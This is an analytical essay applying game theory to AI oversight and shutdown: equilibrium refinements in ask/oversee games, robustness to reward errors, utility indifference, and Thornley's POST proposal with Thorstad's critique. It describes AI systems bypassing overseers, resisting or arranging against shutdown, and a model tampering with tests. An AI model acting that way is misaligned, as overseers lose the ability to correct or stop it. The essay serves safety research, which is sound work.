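In a game with several steps, Selten's players allow for their own future slips as well as other people's. Another of van Damme's examples shows how this affects deference. Suppose an AI can hand a task to the human or keep it. If it hands the task over and the human does it correctly, the AI gets 1 and the human gets 2. If it keeps the task and does it correctly, both get 1. A slip by whoever does the task leaves both with 0. An AI that expects to slip more often than the human will hand the task over, so deference is a perfect equilibrium.

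Van Damme proposed a variant in 1984, quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for other people's slips but not their own. The AI then expects exactly 1 from keeping the task and slightly less from handing it over, so it keeps the task. The game theorist Jean-François Mertens argued that the variant was the better concept, but it ignores a good reason for a fallible AI to defer, which is that the AI itself might slip. Perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium disagree here only because the AI gets 1 from a correct result whoever does the task. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove that quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium agree in almost all games. Given Blume and Zame's result, perfect equilibrium then agrees with both.

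Perfection also requires only that an equilibrium survive at least one pattern of trembles. Strict perfection, which Akira Okada introduced in 1981, requires it to survive every pattern (Aliprantis and Topolyan, 2009, *Continuity and Equilibrium Stability*).

A game from Myerson's *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (1978) shows the difference. Dán's *Computational Game Theory* (2025) works through it with numbers. Both players receive the same payoff. The action labels are added here to match the running example.

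| | Human oversees | Human trusts | Human's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI asks** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **AI plays** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **AI's third action** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

The four top-left cells are the lava square without penalties for precautions, rescaled so that averting the harm is worth 1. In that smaller game, play/trust is not perfect. The third actions are ruinous, and they are weakly dominated by playing for the AI and by trusting for the human, so neither player has a reason to choose one.

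Suppose the human means to trust, but oversees by mistake with probability a and takes her ruinous third action by mistake with probability b. Asking is worth a − 9b to the AI and playing is worth −7b, so playing is at least as good whenever b is at least half of a. Dán sets both probabilities to ε, which gives −8ε for asking and −7ε for playing. The human's calculation is identical. Two actions that nobody would take on purpose have therefore made play/trust perfect. It is not strictly perfect, because it fails when b is less than half of a.

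Myerson's remedy was to restrict the trembles. In a proper equilibrium, mistakes that lose a player more must be much rarer than those that lose less, with the ratio of their probabilities shrinking to zero. When the AI plays, accidental oversight loses the human almost nothing, while her third action loses her about 7. Her third action must therefore be far rarer, so the AI prefers to ask. Of the game's three pure-strategy equilibria, only ask/oversee is proper.

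The paper *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that Myerson's concept assumes without justification that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones. Kajii and Morris report a broader complaint from Kreps and others that the refinements literature leaves trembles unexplained. Myerson's assumption is plausible for a person who takes special care with a dangerous control, but less so for a trained model, which may have had the least practice in the rare situations where mistakes do the most damage.

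The same assumption can also eliminate a safe equilibrium. In a third game from van Damme, read here as an oversight problem, the AI can defer, which gives each player 2, or bypass the overseer skilfully or clumsily. The overseer can let a bypass stand or shut the AI down, but she must choose without knowing which kind of bypass it is. Each entry gives the AI's payoff, then the overseer's. Van Damme leaves the last number open, so the 3 here is only an example.

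| | Overseer lets a bypass stand | Overseer shuts the AI down |
|---|---|---|
| **AI defers** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Skilful bypass** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Clumsy bypass** | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

The AI defers if it expects the overseer to shut it down after a bypass. Shutdown is the overseer's best response if clumsy bypasses are more than half as likely as skilful ones. Trembling-hand perfection allows slips in that ratio, so the equilibrium in which the AI defers is perfect. It is not proper, because properness requires mistakes that lose a player more to be far rarer, and a clumsy bypass loses the AI more than a skilful one. With clumsy bypasses that rare, the overseer prefers to let a bypass stand, and the AI no longer defers. The safe equilibrium holds only if the overseer can reasonably suspect that an AI that bypasses her is malfunctioning.

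The usual refinements never remove strict equilibria. With penalties of 0.1 for precautions, play/trust and ask/oversee on the lava square are both perfect, strictly perfect and proper.

### When the overseer is rarely needed

Game theorists call a situation off-path if it never arises while everyone follows the equilibrium. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) describes refinements of Nash equilibrium as ways to fix its weaknesses in these situations, which matter in practice because artificial agents usually interact with people of bounded rationality. When an AI is reliable, nearly every situation that needs its overseer is off-path or close to it.

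A Nash equilibrium can include a very bad plan for an event of probability zero, because that plan has no effect on expected payoffs. Small probabilities create a similar problem, because the more rarely the AI asks, the weaker the human's incentive to be ready. In the original lava game, she prefers to trust if she expects the AI to ask less than once in 500 times.

The AI may also have no way to find out whether she is ready, because in Tong's game it cannot observe her choice when it plays. Suppose she oversees every time, but the AI wrongly believes that she would trust. It plays every time, the harm happens every time, and neither player sees anything that contradicts their beliefs. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players need to be right only about the actions they observe. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the AI would gain 49.8 by asking. A single request, even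 an accidental one, would correct the AI's belief, which is an argument for scheduling some requests as drills.

Sometimes no single plan is best for every slip. In another of van Damme's games, the first player has a safe option worth 2 and could get at most 1 by leaving it. The first player can leave by mistake in two ways, and the second player's best reply to one is her worst reply to the other. Suppose the first player is an AI whose safe option is to defer, and the second is its overseer. Her best contingency plan depends on which slip is more likely, so no equilibrium of the game is strictly perfect. The AI still defers in every equilibrium, so its behaviour is robust even though her plan is not. Cases like this led Elon Kohlberg and Mertens to test whole sets of equilibria for what they called strategic stability.

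After seeing a slip, the overseer must judge what it implies about the AI's next move. Selten's trembles are independent, so one mistake is no evidence that another will follow. Van Damme cites several critics who reject this assumption of persistent rationality. The assumption fits software particularly badly, since a fault that caused one bypass will often still be there at the next step. The bypass may also have been deliberate. Under forward induction, a player who sees a surprising move first looks for a rational plan behind it, and treats it as a mistake only if no such plan exists. If an AI gives up a guaranteed payoff of 2 to enter a situation where it could get 3 or 1, an overseer who reasons this way concludes that it is aiming for the 3.

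Ganzfried (2022), in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium*, proposes an equilibrium refinement for a player who has already seen the opponent make a mistake. Earlier concepts fix a complete set of strategies before play begins, and trembling-hand perfection gives every action some chance of being played by mistake. Ganzfried's concept assumes only that the observed action had positive probability and that the opponent otherwise plays as rationally as possible. The player recomputes the response after each new observation. The concept selects a single equilibrium in a simplified poker game where older refinements leave a continuum. Ganzfried proves that such an equilibrium exists in two-player zero-sum games. Oversight games are usually not zero-sum, but the definition still applies to them.

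An example with illustrative numbers shows how much this can change an overseer's response. An AI knows whether a task is routine or hazardous, and the two are equally likely. The AI and the overseer receive the same payoff, which is 0 if the AI asks first, so the AI should always ask. The overseer finds that the AI has started without asking, and she doesn't know which kind of task it is.

| | She lets it continue | She halts it |
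|---|---|---|
| **Routine task** | −1 | −3 |
| **Hazardous task** | −50 | −10 |

If the AI is equally likely to slip on either kind of task, the overseer should halt it, because halting has an expected payoff of −6.5 and letting it continue has −25.5. Trembling-hand perfection allows either response, because trembles can make either kind of task the more likely source of the slip. Observable perfect equilibrium allows her only to let the AI continue. Whatever she plans to do, starting without asking loses less on a routine task, so an AI that is as rational as possible would slip there, and she infers that the task is routine.

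That inference makes sense when a competent poker player makes an odd bet, but an AI system may be most likely to fail on unfamiliar and hazardous tasks. If the overseer lets it continue on such a task, she gets −50 instead of −10. With these payoffs, she should let the AI continue only if she is more than about 95 percent sure that the task is routine.

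## Which equilibria survive a slightly wrong reward?

Game theorists call an error in reward a payoff perturbation. The margin of a strict equilibrium determines how large an error it can survive.

### Half the margin

Suppose every entry in a payoff table may be wrong by up to δ in either direction. A player deciding whether to deviate compares the payoff for staying with the payoff for leaving. At worst, the true payoff for staying is δ lower than the designers thought and the true payoff for leaving is δ higher, so the gap between them shrinks by 2δ. A strict equilibrium therefore survives any payoff error smaller than half its margin.

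Ask/oversee on the lava square has a margin of 49.9, so it survives errors smaller than 24.95, even if every entry is wrong at once. Play/trust has a margin of 0.1, so it survives only errors smaller than 0.05.

Few real errors follow the worst pattern. A more likely one is that training has given the AI an unintended bonus b whenever it plays. When the human oversees, asking gives the AI −0.2 and playing now gives it −50.1 + b, so it keeps asking as long as b is at most 49.9. The human's payoffs have not changed, so she keeps overseeing. The equilibrium tolerates a bonus equal to its whole margin, not half, because only one side of the comparison moves. (The confident AI in the off-switch example tolerated a bonus of only 0.06.)

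A bonus far below 49.9 may still stop the AI from asking if it is unsure whether the human will oversee it. The AI prefers to ask only if it expects oversight with a probability above (0.1 + b)/50. That threshold is 0.2 percent without a bonus and 20.2 percent with a bonus of 10.

An error in the other direction can help. If the AI gets an unintended bonus of 0.11 for asking, it prefers to ask even when the human trusts. The human then prefers to oversee, so play/trust is no longer an equilibrium. But the bonus also applies on squares with no lava nearby, where the AI's preference for playing over asking is also only 0.1. The AI now asks unnecessarily on those squares, and each request lowers the human's payoff by 0.1.

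### Equilibria that survive as a group

An equilibrium can survive payoff errors without being strict. Game theorists call an equilibrium essential if every game with nearly the same payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. This is the persistence standard applied to errors in reward alone. The mixed equilibrium on the lava square is essential because small payoff errors shift its probabilities only slightly.

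Lotidis, Bambos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, set a stricter standard, requiring an equilibrium to stay exactly where it is after any small change to the payoffs. The two strict equilibria on the lava square meet this standard, but the mixed one does not. When choices are continuous, such as what share of requests to check, an overseer who weighs the benefit of one more check against the effort will usually adjust the share after any change in payoffs. She is more likely to keep the same share if it is at an extreme, such as checking everything.

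As with trembles, some equilibria fail the essential test individually but pass it as a group. If an AI strictly prefers to wait for approval, all the overseer's plans for responding to a bypass are equally good. A tiny error that makes one plan easier to maintain eliminates the equilibria that use the others, but the AI still waits in every nearby game.

The equilibria of any finite game form a finite number of connected components, and a component is essential if every sufficiently close game has an equilibrium near it. *Some further results on the stability of Ky Fan's points* proves that every game in the class it studies has at least one essential component. *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs* gives a related result for players who are nearly certain of each other's payoffs. A typical game with several steps may have no robust equilibrium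 behaviour, but it has at least one robust outcome.

Whether a component survives depends on an integer called its index. For the lava square, we can draw a curve with the probability of oversight on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the new probability after the AI responds to the first one and the human responds to the AI. Equilibria lie where the curve meets the diagonal, because the probability stays the same there. A crossing from above the diagonal to below it has index +1, and a crossing from below to above has index −1. If we smooth the players' responses slightly, the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it, so the indices add up to +1.

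On the lava square, the curve crosses downwards near zero (play/trust), upwards near 0.002 (the mixed equilibrium) and downwards again near one (ask/oversee). The indices are +1, −1 and +1, which sum to +1. Strict equilibria always have index +1. The sum also explains why a game without degenerate ties has an odd number of equilibria, a fact noted in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*.

A small change to the curve moves a point where it crosses the diagonal but cannot remove it. If the curve only touches the diagonal and turns back, the index is zero and a small change can separate the two. Tong's rule, which penalizes overseeing only if the AI asks, produces a component with index zero. In it, the AI plays and the human oversees with any probability up to about 0.002, since her choice makes no difference. If an error adds 0.001 to her reward for overseeing while the AI plays, she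 always oversees, the AI asks, and the component vanishes. If the error subtracts 0.001 instead, the component splits into a strict equilibrium with index +1 and a mixed one with index −1. The total index is zero in both cases because, according to *Characterization of Hyperstability*, a component's index equals the sum of the indices of the equilibria near it in any sufficiently close game.

Kohlberg and Mertens defined two standards for sets of equilibria in 1986. A stable set is a minimal set that has an equilibrium near it under every pattern of sufficiently small trembles. A hyperstable set must have an equilibrium near it under every small payoff error, both in the original game and in every equivalent version, such as one that lists the same strategy twice under different names.

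Hyperstability covers more errors because trembles are equivalent to a special kind of payoff error. If the human means to trust but oversees by mistake 1 percent of the time, the AI's payoff from asking rises from −50.1 to about −49.6, just as it would if that entry in the payoff table were changed. Under Tong's rule, trembles can only make overseeing more attractive, whereas a payoff error can make it more or less attractive. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, nevertheless prefer a version of stability that Mertens later strengthened, because hyperstability can accept sets containing weakly dominated strategies.

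In *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Pahl and Pimienta (2024) prove that in two-player games with generic payoffs (those without certain exact coincidences), a component is hyperstable if and only if its index is not zero. Earlier work had shown that a non-zero index guarantees survival. The new result is that any component with index zero can be destroyed by some small error in some equivalent game. Govindan and Wilson report that a second paper extends the theorem to any number of players, and they conjecture that the theorem fails for some games with non-generic payoffs. Common-payoff games need separate checking because identical payoffs for two players are one such coincidence.

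The theorem can also show that a safe equilibrium is fragile. In van Damme's threat game, the AI waits because the overseer threatens to shut it down. Waiting is an equilibrium if she would carry out the threat with probability at least two thirds. In the other equilibrium, the AI acts alone and she lets it. That equilibrium is strict and has index +1, which leaves index zero for the component based on the threat. This component survives small errors in the values of the three outcomes. It disappears if keeping the shutdown procedure ready slightly lowers the overseer's payoff, because she then prefers to drop the threat, and the AI acts alone.

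The index measures whether an equilibrium persists, not whether it is safe, and play/trust has the same index as ask/oversee in the original lava game. Govindan and Wilson call checking full stability "a forbidding task" in applications. They suggest approximations, such as eliminating dominated strategies first and then testing what remains against errors chosen for the problem. For an oversight game, an obvious error to test is a bonus for acting without asking.

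### When the AI gains, can the human lose?

Margins and indices show whether behaviour lasts. Overman and Bayati's local alignment theorem is about who benefits when it changes. In their game, a player's value is the expected sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

In a potential game, each player's value is the shared potential plus a private term that depends only on the other player's strategy. When the AI switches from asking to playing in one state, its private term stays the same, so it gains only if the potential rises. The human's value changes by the same amount as the potential, plus any change in her private term. The ask-burden assumption is that her private term does not fall when the AI stops asking. Under this assumption, she cannot lose from a switch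 that benefits the AI.

The assumption fails if the human benefits privately from being asked, perhaps because requests teach her how the system works. If this benefit were worth 2 to her per request, and the potential rose by 0.5 when the AI stopped asking, she would lose 1.5.

An unintended bonus b for playing also violates the theorem's condition. The lava game with this bonus is still a potential game, with b added to the potential whenever the AI plays. The human does not receive the bonus, so her private term must subtract it, which means that term falls by b when the AI switches from ask to play. The theorem therefore stops applying at any b above zero, although ask/oversee remains an equilibrium up to b = 49.9. For a single decision, the AI switches only if the human's loss is at most b, which limits the damage.

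Overman and Bayati describe one setting meant to satisfy the theorem without identical rewards. The human's only intervention is shutdown, only she bears the burden of requests, and she values the proposed action at least as highly as the AI does. The last condition excludes an AI that overvalues its own proposals relative to her. The requirement is stricter for a single decision, where a shared potential exists only if both players value the action equally.

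A further result drops the ask-burden assumption and allows rewards to differ slightly. Each player's reward at each step is a shared reward plus a private error of at most κ. Over time, these errors change a player's value by at most κ + κγ + κγ² + …, which equals κ/(1 − γ). Comparing two strategies for two players involves four such errors, so if the AI gains by switching from ask to play, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ).

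The table shows this bound for κ = 0.01, a tenth of the penalty for asking.

| Discount factor γ | Rough horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Most the human can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 40 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 400 |

The bound is 4 at the gridworld's discount factor of 0.99. At 0.999, it is nearly as large as the penalty for walking into the lava, so it no longer rules out much. Designers would have to make the reward ten times more accurate at every step to keep the bound at 4 over this tenfold longer horizon.

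The bound is for the worst case, where errors always point in the worst direction and the AI's switch changes everything that follows. Often the switch changes less. If asking and playing lead back to the same situation after five steps, with no return to the state where the AI switched, later errors cancel and the human can lose at most 0.2. The bound also does not grow with the number of states in which the AI stops asking, provided the AI gains overall and the human's strategy stays fixed. If she adapts and the AI then switches again, she can lose up to the bound again.

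Overman and Bayati show that if the two players' values never differ by more than some amount, and the AI gains more than twice that amount by playing, the human gains too. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the values can differ by at most 2, so the human gains whenever the AI gains more than 4.

They also calculate how large the safety penalty must be to ensure that every strategy maximising the shared payoff is safe. With the gridworld's numbers, the penalty must exceed 20 divided by the smallest probability of harm under any unsafe strategy. If every unsafe strategy is certain to cause harm, the chosen penalty of 50 is enough. If some cause harm only 30 percent of the time, it must exceed 67. No finite penalty meets the condition if players can randomise freely, because they can make the probability of harm as small as they like. The proof also counts future violations at full weight, although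 the payoff discounts them, so a violation 100 steps away would need a penalty about 2.7 times as large.

### Small errors that flip behaviour

An equilibrium can survive an error even if the players stop following it. Suppose a puddle has a penalty of exactly 0.2, and asking and overseeing each carry the usual penalty of 0.1. Ask/oversee and play/trust both give −0.2, and a mismatch gives −0.3. Both equilibria are strict, with margins of 0.1, so both survive a small change in the puddle penalty. But a training method that finds the best joint behaviour will choose ask/oversee if the penalty is 0.201 and play/trust if it is 0.199.

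*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses such reversals for a single decision-maker, here the AI with the human's strategy held fixed. If the reward changes by at most ε everywhere, the value of each action under optimal play changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). The optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, also changes smoothly as long as every situation has only one best action.

The optimal policy can change abruptly when two actions are tied. Xu proves this by taking two equally good actions, raising the value of one by ε, and working backwards to a reward function that would produce those values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most (1 + γ)ε, but now only one of the actions is optimal. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, an arbitrarily small error in the reward can change the optimal policy. Choosing at random between the tied actions does not prevent this, because a policy that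 chose each action half the time must now choose one of them every time. Some shutdown proposals deliberately make the AI indifferent, which creates this kind of tie.

The flip need not do much harm. If the reward is accurate to within ε, a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true value. In the puddle example, the two behaviours differ by only 0.001. The harm can be much larger if the reward omits something important, because actions that are tied under the reward may then differ greatly in what people care about. In Xu's terms, the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part, and a policy can be optimal for the training reward while ignoring the missing part.

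Xu reviews, among other evidence, coding experiments with OpenAI's o3-mini models. The model learned to tamper with the tests when the grader checked only whether they passed, but not when the grader penalised tampering. This supports the point about missing rewards better than it supports the theorem about ties. Accepting cheating as a solution is a large grading error, and the result can be explained without a tie.

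Regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective that discourages extreme policies, can make the policy change smoothly with the reward again. Xu studies an entropy bonus, weighted by a temperature α, that rewards the AI for spreading probability over several actions. With this bonus, a reward change of at most ε shifts the probability of any action by at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)).

The table applies this guarantee to a reward error of 0.01 with γ = 0.99. The last two columns show what the AI does when the human acts correctly and the choice affects only the current square.

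| Temperature α | Largest shift in the probability of asking | Plays beside the lava | Asks on a safe square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No useful limit | Almost never | 0.7% |
| 1 | 50 percentage points | Almost never | 48% |
| 5 | 10 percentage points | 0.005% | 50% |
| 50 | 1 percentage point | 27% | 50% |

At a temperature high enough to limit the shift to one percentage point, the agent enters the lava more than a quarter of the time. At temperatures of 1 and 5, it almost always avoids the lava but asks on about half of safe squares, because the penalty of 0.1 is too small to outweigh the bonus for randomness. Xu describes the general tradeoff as giving up some reward for stability, with less decisive behaviour as a result.

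A little randomness can still be useful because it eliminates play/trust, just as accidental slips do. If both players choose with a temperature of 0.02, a human who would otherwise trust oversees about 0.7 percent of the time, above the AI's threshold of 0.2 percent. That temperature is too low for the smoothness guarantee to be meaningful.

Developers more often use another kind of regularisation, which penalises a model for moving away from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. Xu notes that this breaks ties in favour of the earlier behaviour. Whether this helps with oversight depends on what that behaviour was, since a model that rarely asked before reinforcement learning will tend to resolve a tie by not asking.

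### Stability with several objectives

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, prove a smoothness result for a game whose players are competing objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model with fixed weights writes a response one token, or word fragment, at a time. Each objective offers the model incentives to choose particular tokens, up to a cap that depends on the user's priorities. The model maximises the total incentive minus a penalty for departing from its original probabilities. A parameter τ (tau) sets the strength of that penalty.

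Chen and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy is unique, so this game has no counterpart to play/trust. Their local-stability theorem shows that small errors in the rewards, or in the original model's probabilities, change the equilibrium policy at most in proportion to their size. The theorem requires τ to be large enough and assumes that small errors do not change which incentives are zero, which are at their cap and which are in between. The second assumption is standard in this kind of analysis, but it excludes the borderline cases where behaviour is most likely to change abruptly. For example, if an incentive is zero only because two considerations exactly balance, an arbitrarily small error can make it positive.

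The condition on τ is demanding. With N candidate tokens and J objectives, it is

τ > 2N²JR / (p(1 − (N − 1)p))

where p is a lower bound on the probability of every candidate token, and R is an upper bound on the distance between what an objective values and what it offers. The safety experiments used 50 candidate tokens, two objectives and a τ of 0.1. Even with the most favourable value of p, the theorem then requires τ to be above 1.96 million times R. At 0.1, it would apply only if R were below about 0.00000005.

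If R were 1, a τ large enough for the theorem would make the model almost impossible to steer, because an incentive of 1 would change the relative odds of two tokens by only about one part in two million. Chen and colleagues describe the dependence on the number of tokens as a conservative worst case. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so the system may well be stable at the setting they used, although the theorem does not prove it.

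## Does deference built on indifference survive?

Utility indifference is the best-known shutdown proposal that deliberately creates a tie. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Nate Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues examined it in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. According to the restatement of their aims in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an AI with a shutdown button should shut down when someone presses it, and should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press.

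### Compensation for shutting down

Suppose an AI expects a payoff of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down, so it has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. Utility indifference cancels that reason with a reward that makes up the difference. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an algorithm for this, with one utility function for the normal task, another for behaviour after a shutdown request, and the compensatory reward. Here the compensation is 10, so the AI expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button.

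The AI now neither gains nor loses by interfering, so this arrangement has no margin for payoff errors. On the lava square, ask/oversee could tolerate errors of almost 25. Here, if the designers set the compensation at 9.9, the AI gains by avoiding the button, and if they set it at 10.1, it gains by getting someone to press it.

Carey shows the problem with two games. Both add compensation to the earlier sign-error game, in which the AI could take a detour around the state where the button works. The compensation equals whatever the AI would expect to receive once it had reached that state. In the first game, the detour leaves the AI very slightly worse off. The faulty AI stays on the main path, the human orders it to shut down, and her expected value is positive. In the second game, the detour leaves the AI very slightly better off, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts. The faulty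 AI takes the detour, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected value.

Carey points out that the detour could also represent removing the parts that carry out a shutdown, so compensation gives the AI no firm reason to keep its shutdown button or build one into its successors. Compensating the AI with far more than it expects to lose doesn't help, because then even an AI with the correct reward function shuts itself down, and the human gets nothing.

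A more careful designer could set the compensation equal to what the AI would get by avoiding shutdown, after accounting for the detour. The AI would then be indifferent, and its choice would be undefined. Breaking ties in the human's favour would settle the choice, but Carey objects that the AI would be indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative in every state where it could shut down. It would therefore defer in all of those states, and also whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

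That is a serious drawback for an agent meant to work alone for days, but a tolerable one for a system that needs approval at every step anyway. The tie-breaking rule also fails if the compensation is wrong by even a millionth, because it applies only to exact ties. A rule that deferred whenever two options were within 0.1 of each other would tolerate errors, but only those smaller than 0.1.

### A gap instead of a tie

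Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the exact balance a "knife edge" and tries to do without it. The proposal defines an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. An agent that lacks a preference may be indifferent, in which case any improvement to one option, however small, makes it always choose that option. It may instead have a *preferential gap*, which means that at least some improvements leave it choosing at random.

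Suppose an AI that earns money for its user can choose between a run that ends early and a run that ends late, each earning $5. If the AI is indifferent, adding one cent to the late run makes it choose the late run every time. If it has a gap, it still chooses at random after the extra cent, although it would always take $5.01 over $5 when both runs end at the same time. No ordinary utility function can represent this pattern, because the early run would need the same utility as both the $5 late run and the $5.01 late run, but the $5.01 late run must have more utility than the $5 one.

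Thornley proposes training AIs to have such a gap between every pair of trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything the AI does and encounters up to shutdown. The AI would then have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Human gaps usually close if one option improves enough, but the AI's gaps are meant to stay open whether the longer trajectory earns an extra cent or an extra million dollars.

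An AI that chose at random between lengths might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley answers that a capable AI in the real world never chooses between certain lengths. Whatever it does, it gives some probability to early shutdown and some to late shutdown, and its actions only shift the odds. In Thornley's example, an AI that values only paperclips can allow shutdown or spend resources resisting it:

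| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow** | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| **Resist** | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An AI that maximised the overall average would resist shutdown. But allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip, whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley calls this timestep dominance. One option timestep-dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every possible time of shutdown, and higher for at least one. An AI that never chooses a dominated option will not give up utility to change when it shuts down. The gap makes this rule easier to instil, because an AI with no preference between early and late shutdown has no reason to give up utility to shift from one to the other.

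Carey's pair of games also tests this proposal. Suppose that resisting, instead of using up a paperclip's worth of resources, yields a hundredth of a paperclip more than allowing shutdown. Resisting then gives 1.01 or 3.01 paperclips, compared with 1 or 3 for allowing shutdown, so resisting timestep-dominates and the AI resists. The margin for error is therefore how much the AI loses by resisting. Thornley's proof assumes that the AI loses something, and Thornley argues that it nearly always does, because time, energy and computing power used for resistance can't also go towards the AI's goal. One exception is when the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button. Thornley suggests installing several independent shutdown mechanisms, and training the AI to dislike resisting, since even a weak aversion adds to the loss.

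So deference still needs a margin, but the gap keeps that margin from shrinking as the stakes rise. Suppose the second period is worth V paperclips instead of 2. A compensated AI whose compensation falls 1 percent short of V would lose 1 paperclip by resisting and gain 0.8 × 0.01V, because resisting cuts the chance of early shutdown by 80 percentage points. It resists once V exceeds 125. An AI that obeys timestep dominance allows shutdown however large V is.

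In many choices, no option dominates, so Thornley adds a fuller rule, Neutrality+. The AI adds up its expected utility for each possible time of shutdown, ignoring how likely each time is. This lets it make long-term investments, but it can also favour resistance. Suppose the AI thinks that resisting and surviving would be evidence of its own power, and that it could then make 10 paperclips in the second period. Summed over the two shutdown times, resisting scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3. Thornley replies that an AI that ignores its chances of success would put as little as possible into resisting. In the example, a minimal attempt raises the chance of late shutdown only from 10 to 10.01 percent. The reply is sound as long as minimal attempts rarely succeed.

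The AI could also arrange in advance to resist shutdown. In a case adapted from Soares and colleagues, it can build a robot that will prevent early shutdown only if the AI wins a coin toss. This raises its expected utility given late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.3, while its expected utility given early shutdown stays at 2. The AI builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs $1. If early and late shutdown are weighted equally, the break-even price is about 42 cents, so the margin here depends on how expensive the designers can make such commitments.

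### Can an AI learn a gap and keep it?

Standard training tends to produce fixed choices. Thornley's method gives an agent less reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. It also hides the agent's earlier choices, so the agent can vary the length only by choosing at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the method on small agents that collect coins in grids of up to 25 squares, where stepping on a button delays shutdown. They also fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice descriptions of similar grids.

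Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is. With two lengths, 1 means an even split and 0.75 means roughly 79 to 21. In unseen grids, the small agents scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality, depending on the training algorithm. They collected about three quarters of the coins available for the length they chose, which was 11 and 18 percent better than conventionally trained agents. The language model scored 0.96 for neutrality and collected everything available. An uneven split does little harm to the theory, because any substantial randomness counts as a lack of preference.

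These neutrality scores measure choices between lengths, but the case for safe shutdown also needs the AI not to give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach this. A robot that doesn't care which of two identical coffees it fetches should not bribe the barista for the left one, and its trainers would penalise it if it did. That is plausible for coffee, but high neutrality scores do not show that the AI would be equally restrained about shutdown.

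An old objection is that agents with gaps can be exploited. An AI could swap a late run worth $6 for an early run worth $5, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a late run worth $5. Each swap is permissible, but together they lose $1. Thornley's answer is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it lets past events affect present preferences, but Thornley needs it only to be possible. Resolute choice does narrow the gap, because an AI that has given up the $6 run must refuse the $5 late run, and so acts as if it preferred the early one. An AI that made many such commitments might have few gaps left in practice.

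### Is the protection worth the cost?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether this proposal is needed and whether it gives up too much. The case for needing it rests partly on a theorem from Thornley (2024), which shows that, under six assumptions, an AI that expects to do better if nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent the press. One assumption is that the AI does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens afterwards. Thorstad argues that an AI with some respect for human wishes would care about interfering, at least once a person had asked it to shut down. The request would also be evidence that carrying on was dangerous, as in the off-switch game.

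Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence narrow. In one study, three of thirteen models kept working through a list of maths problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs after learning that the next step would shut them down. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared.

Both points weaken the claim that AIs will resist shutdown by default, but they are less effective against Thornley's proposal as a fallback. For example, a shutdown request would not sway Carey's faulty AI. Thornley calls POST a third line of defence, for cases where designers have failed both to align the AI and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The disagreement is largely about how often both efforts would fail.

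Thorstad notes that a neutral agent gives up reward whenever a longer run would be better. If the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run a coin worth 4, an agent that picks between them with equal probability averages 3. If the long run's coin is worth 400, the agent averages 201, almost half of what it could have collected. By Thornley's account, a deployed AI would not choose at random like this, but it would incur a similar loss in another way. In one of Thornley's examples, an AI can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns another $100 either way if it isn't shut down early. Early shutdown follows honest work 1 percent of the time and theft 99 percent of the time. Honest work therefore averages $100 and theft averages $3, but the AI steals because theft yields $1 more than honest work for each possible time of shutdown.

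Thorstad compares this to the bad argument that you should evade taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will be better off not having paid. The comparison is fair, but it is hard to make the AI less reckless without also making it less safe. An AI that gave up $1 here to lower its chance of shutdown would, for the same reason, give up $1 to disable the button. Thornley proposes shutting the AI down, which it allows, and retraining it to count theft as a loss. This works for mistakes that people can notice and survive.

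### Ranking deference above the task

Instead of balancing an AI's incentives, designers can outweigh them with duties. *Absolutist AI* (2023) calls the balance nearly impossible to achieve, and proposes an AI that would prefer that nobody press the shutdown button but has duties not to interfere and to comply. The designers must then specify those duties without loopholes.

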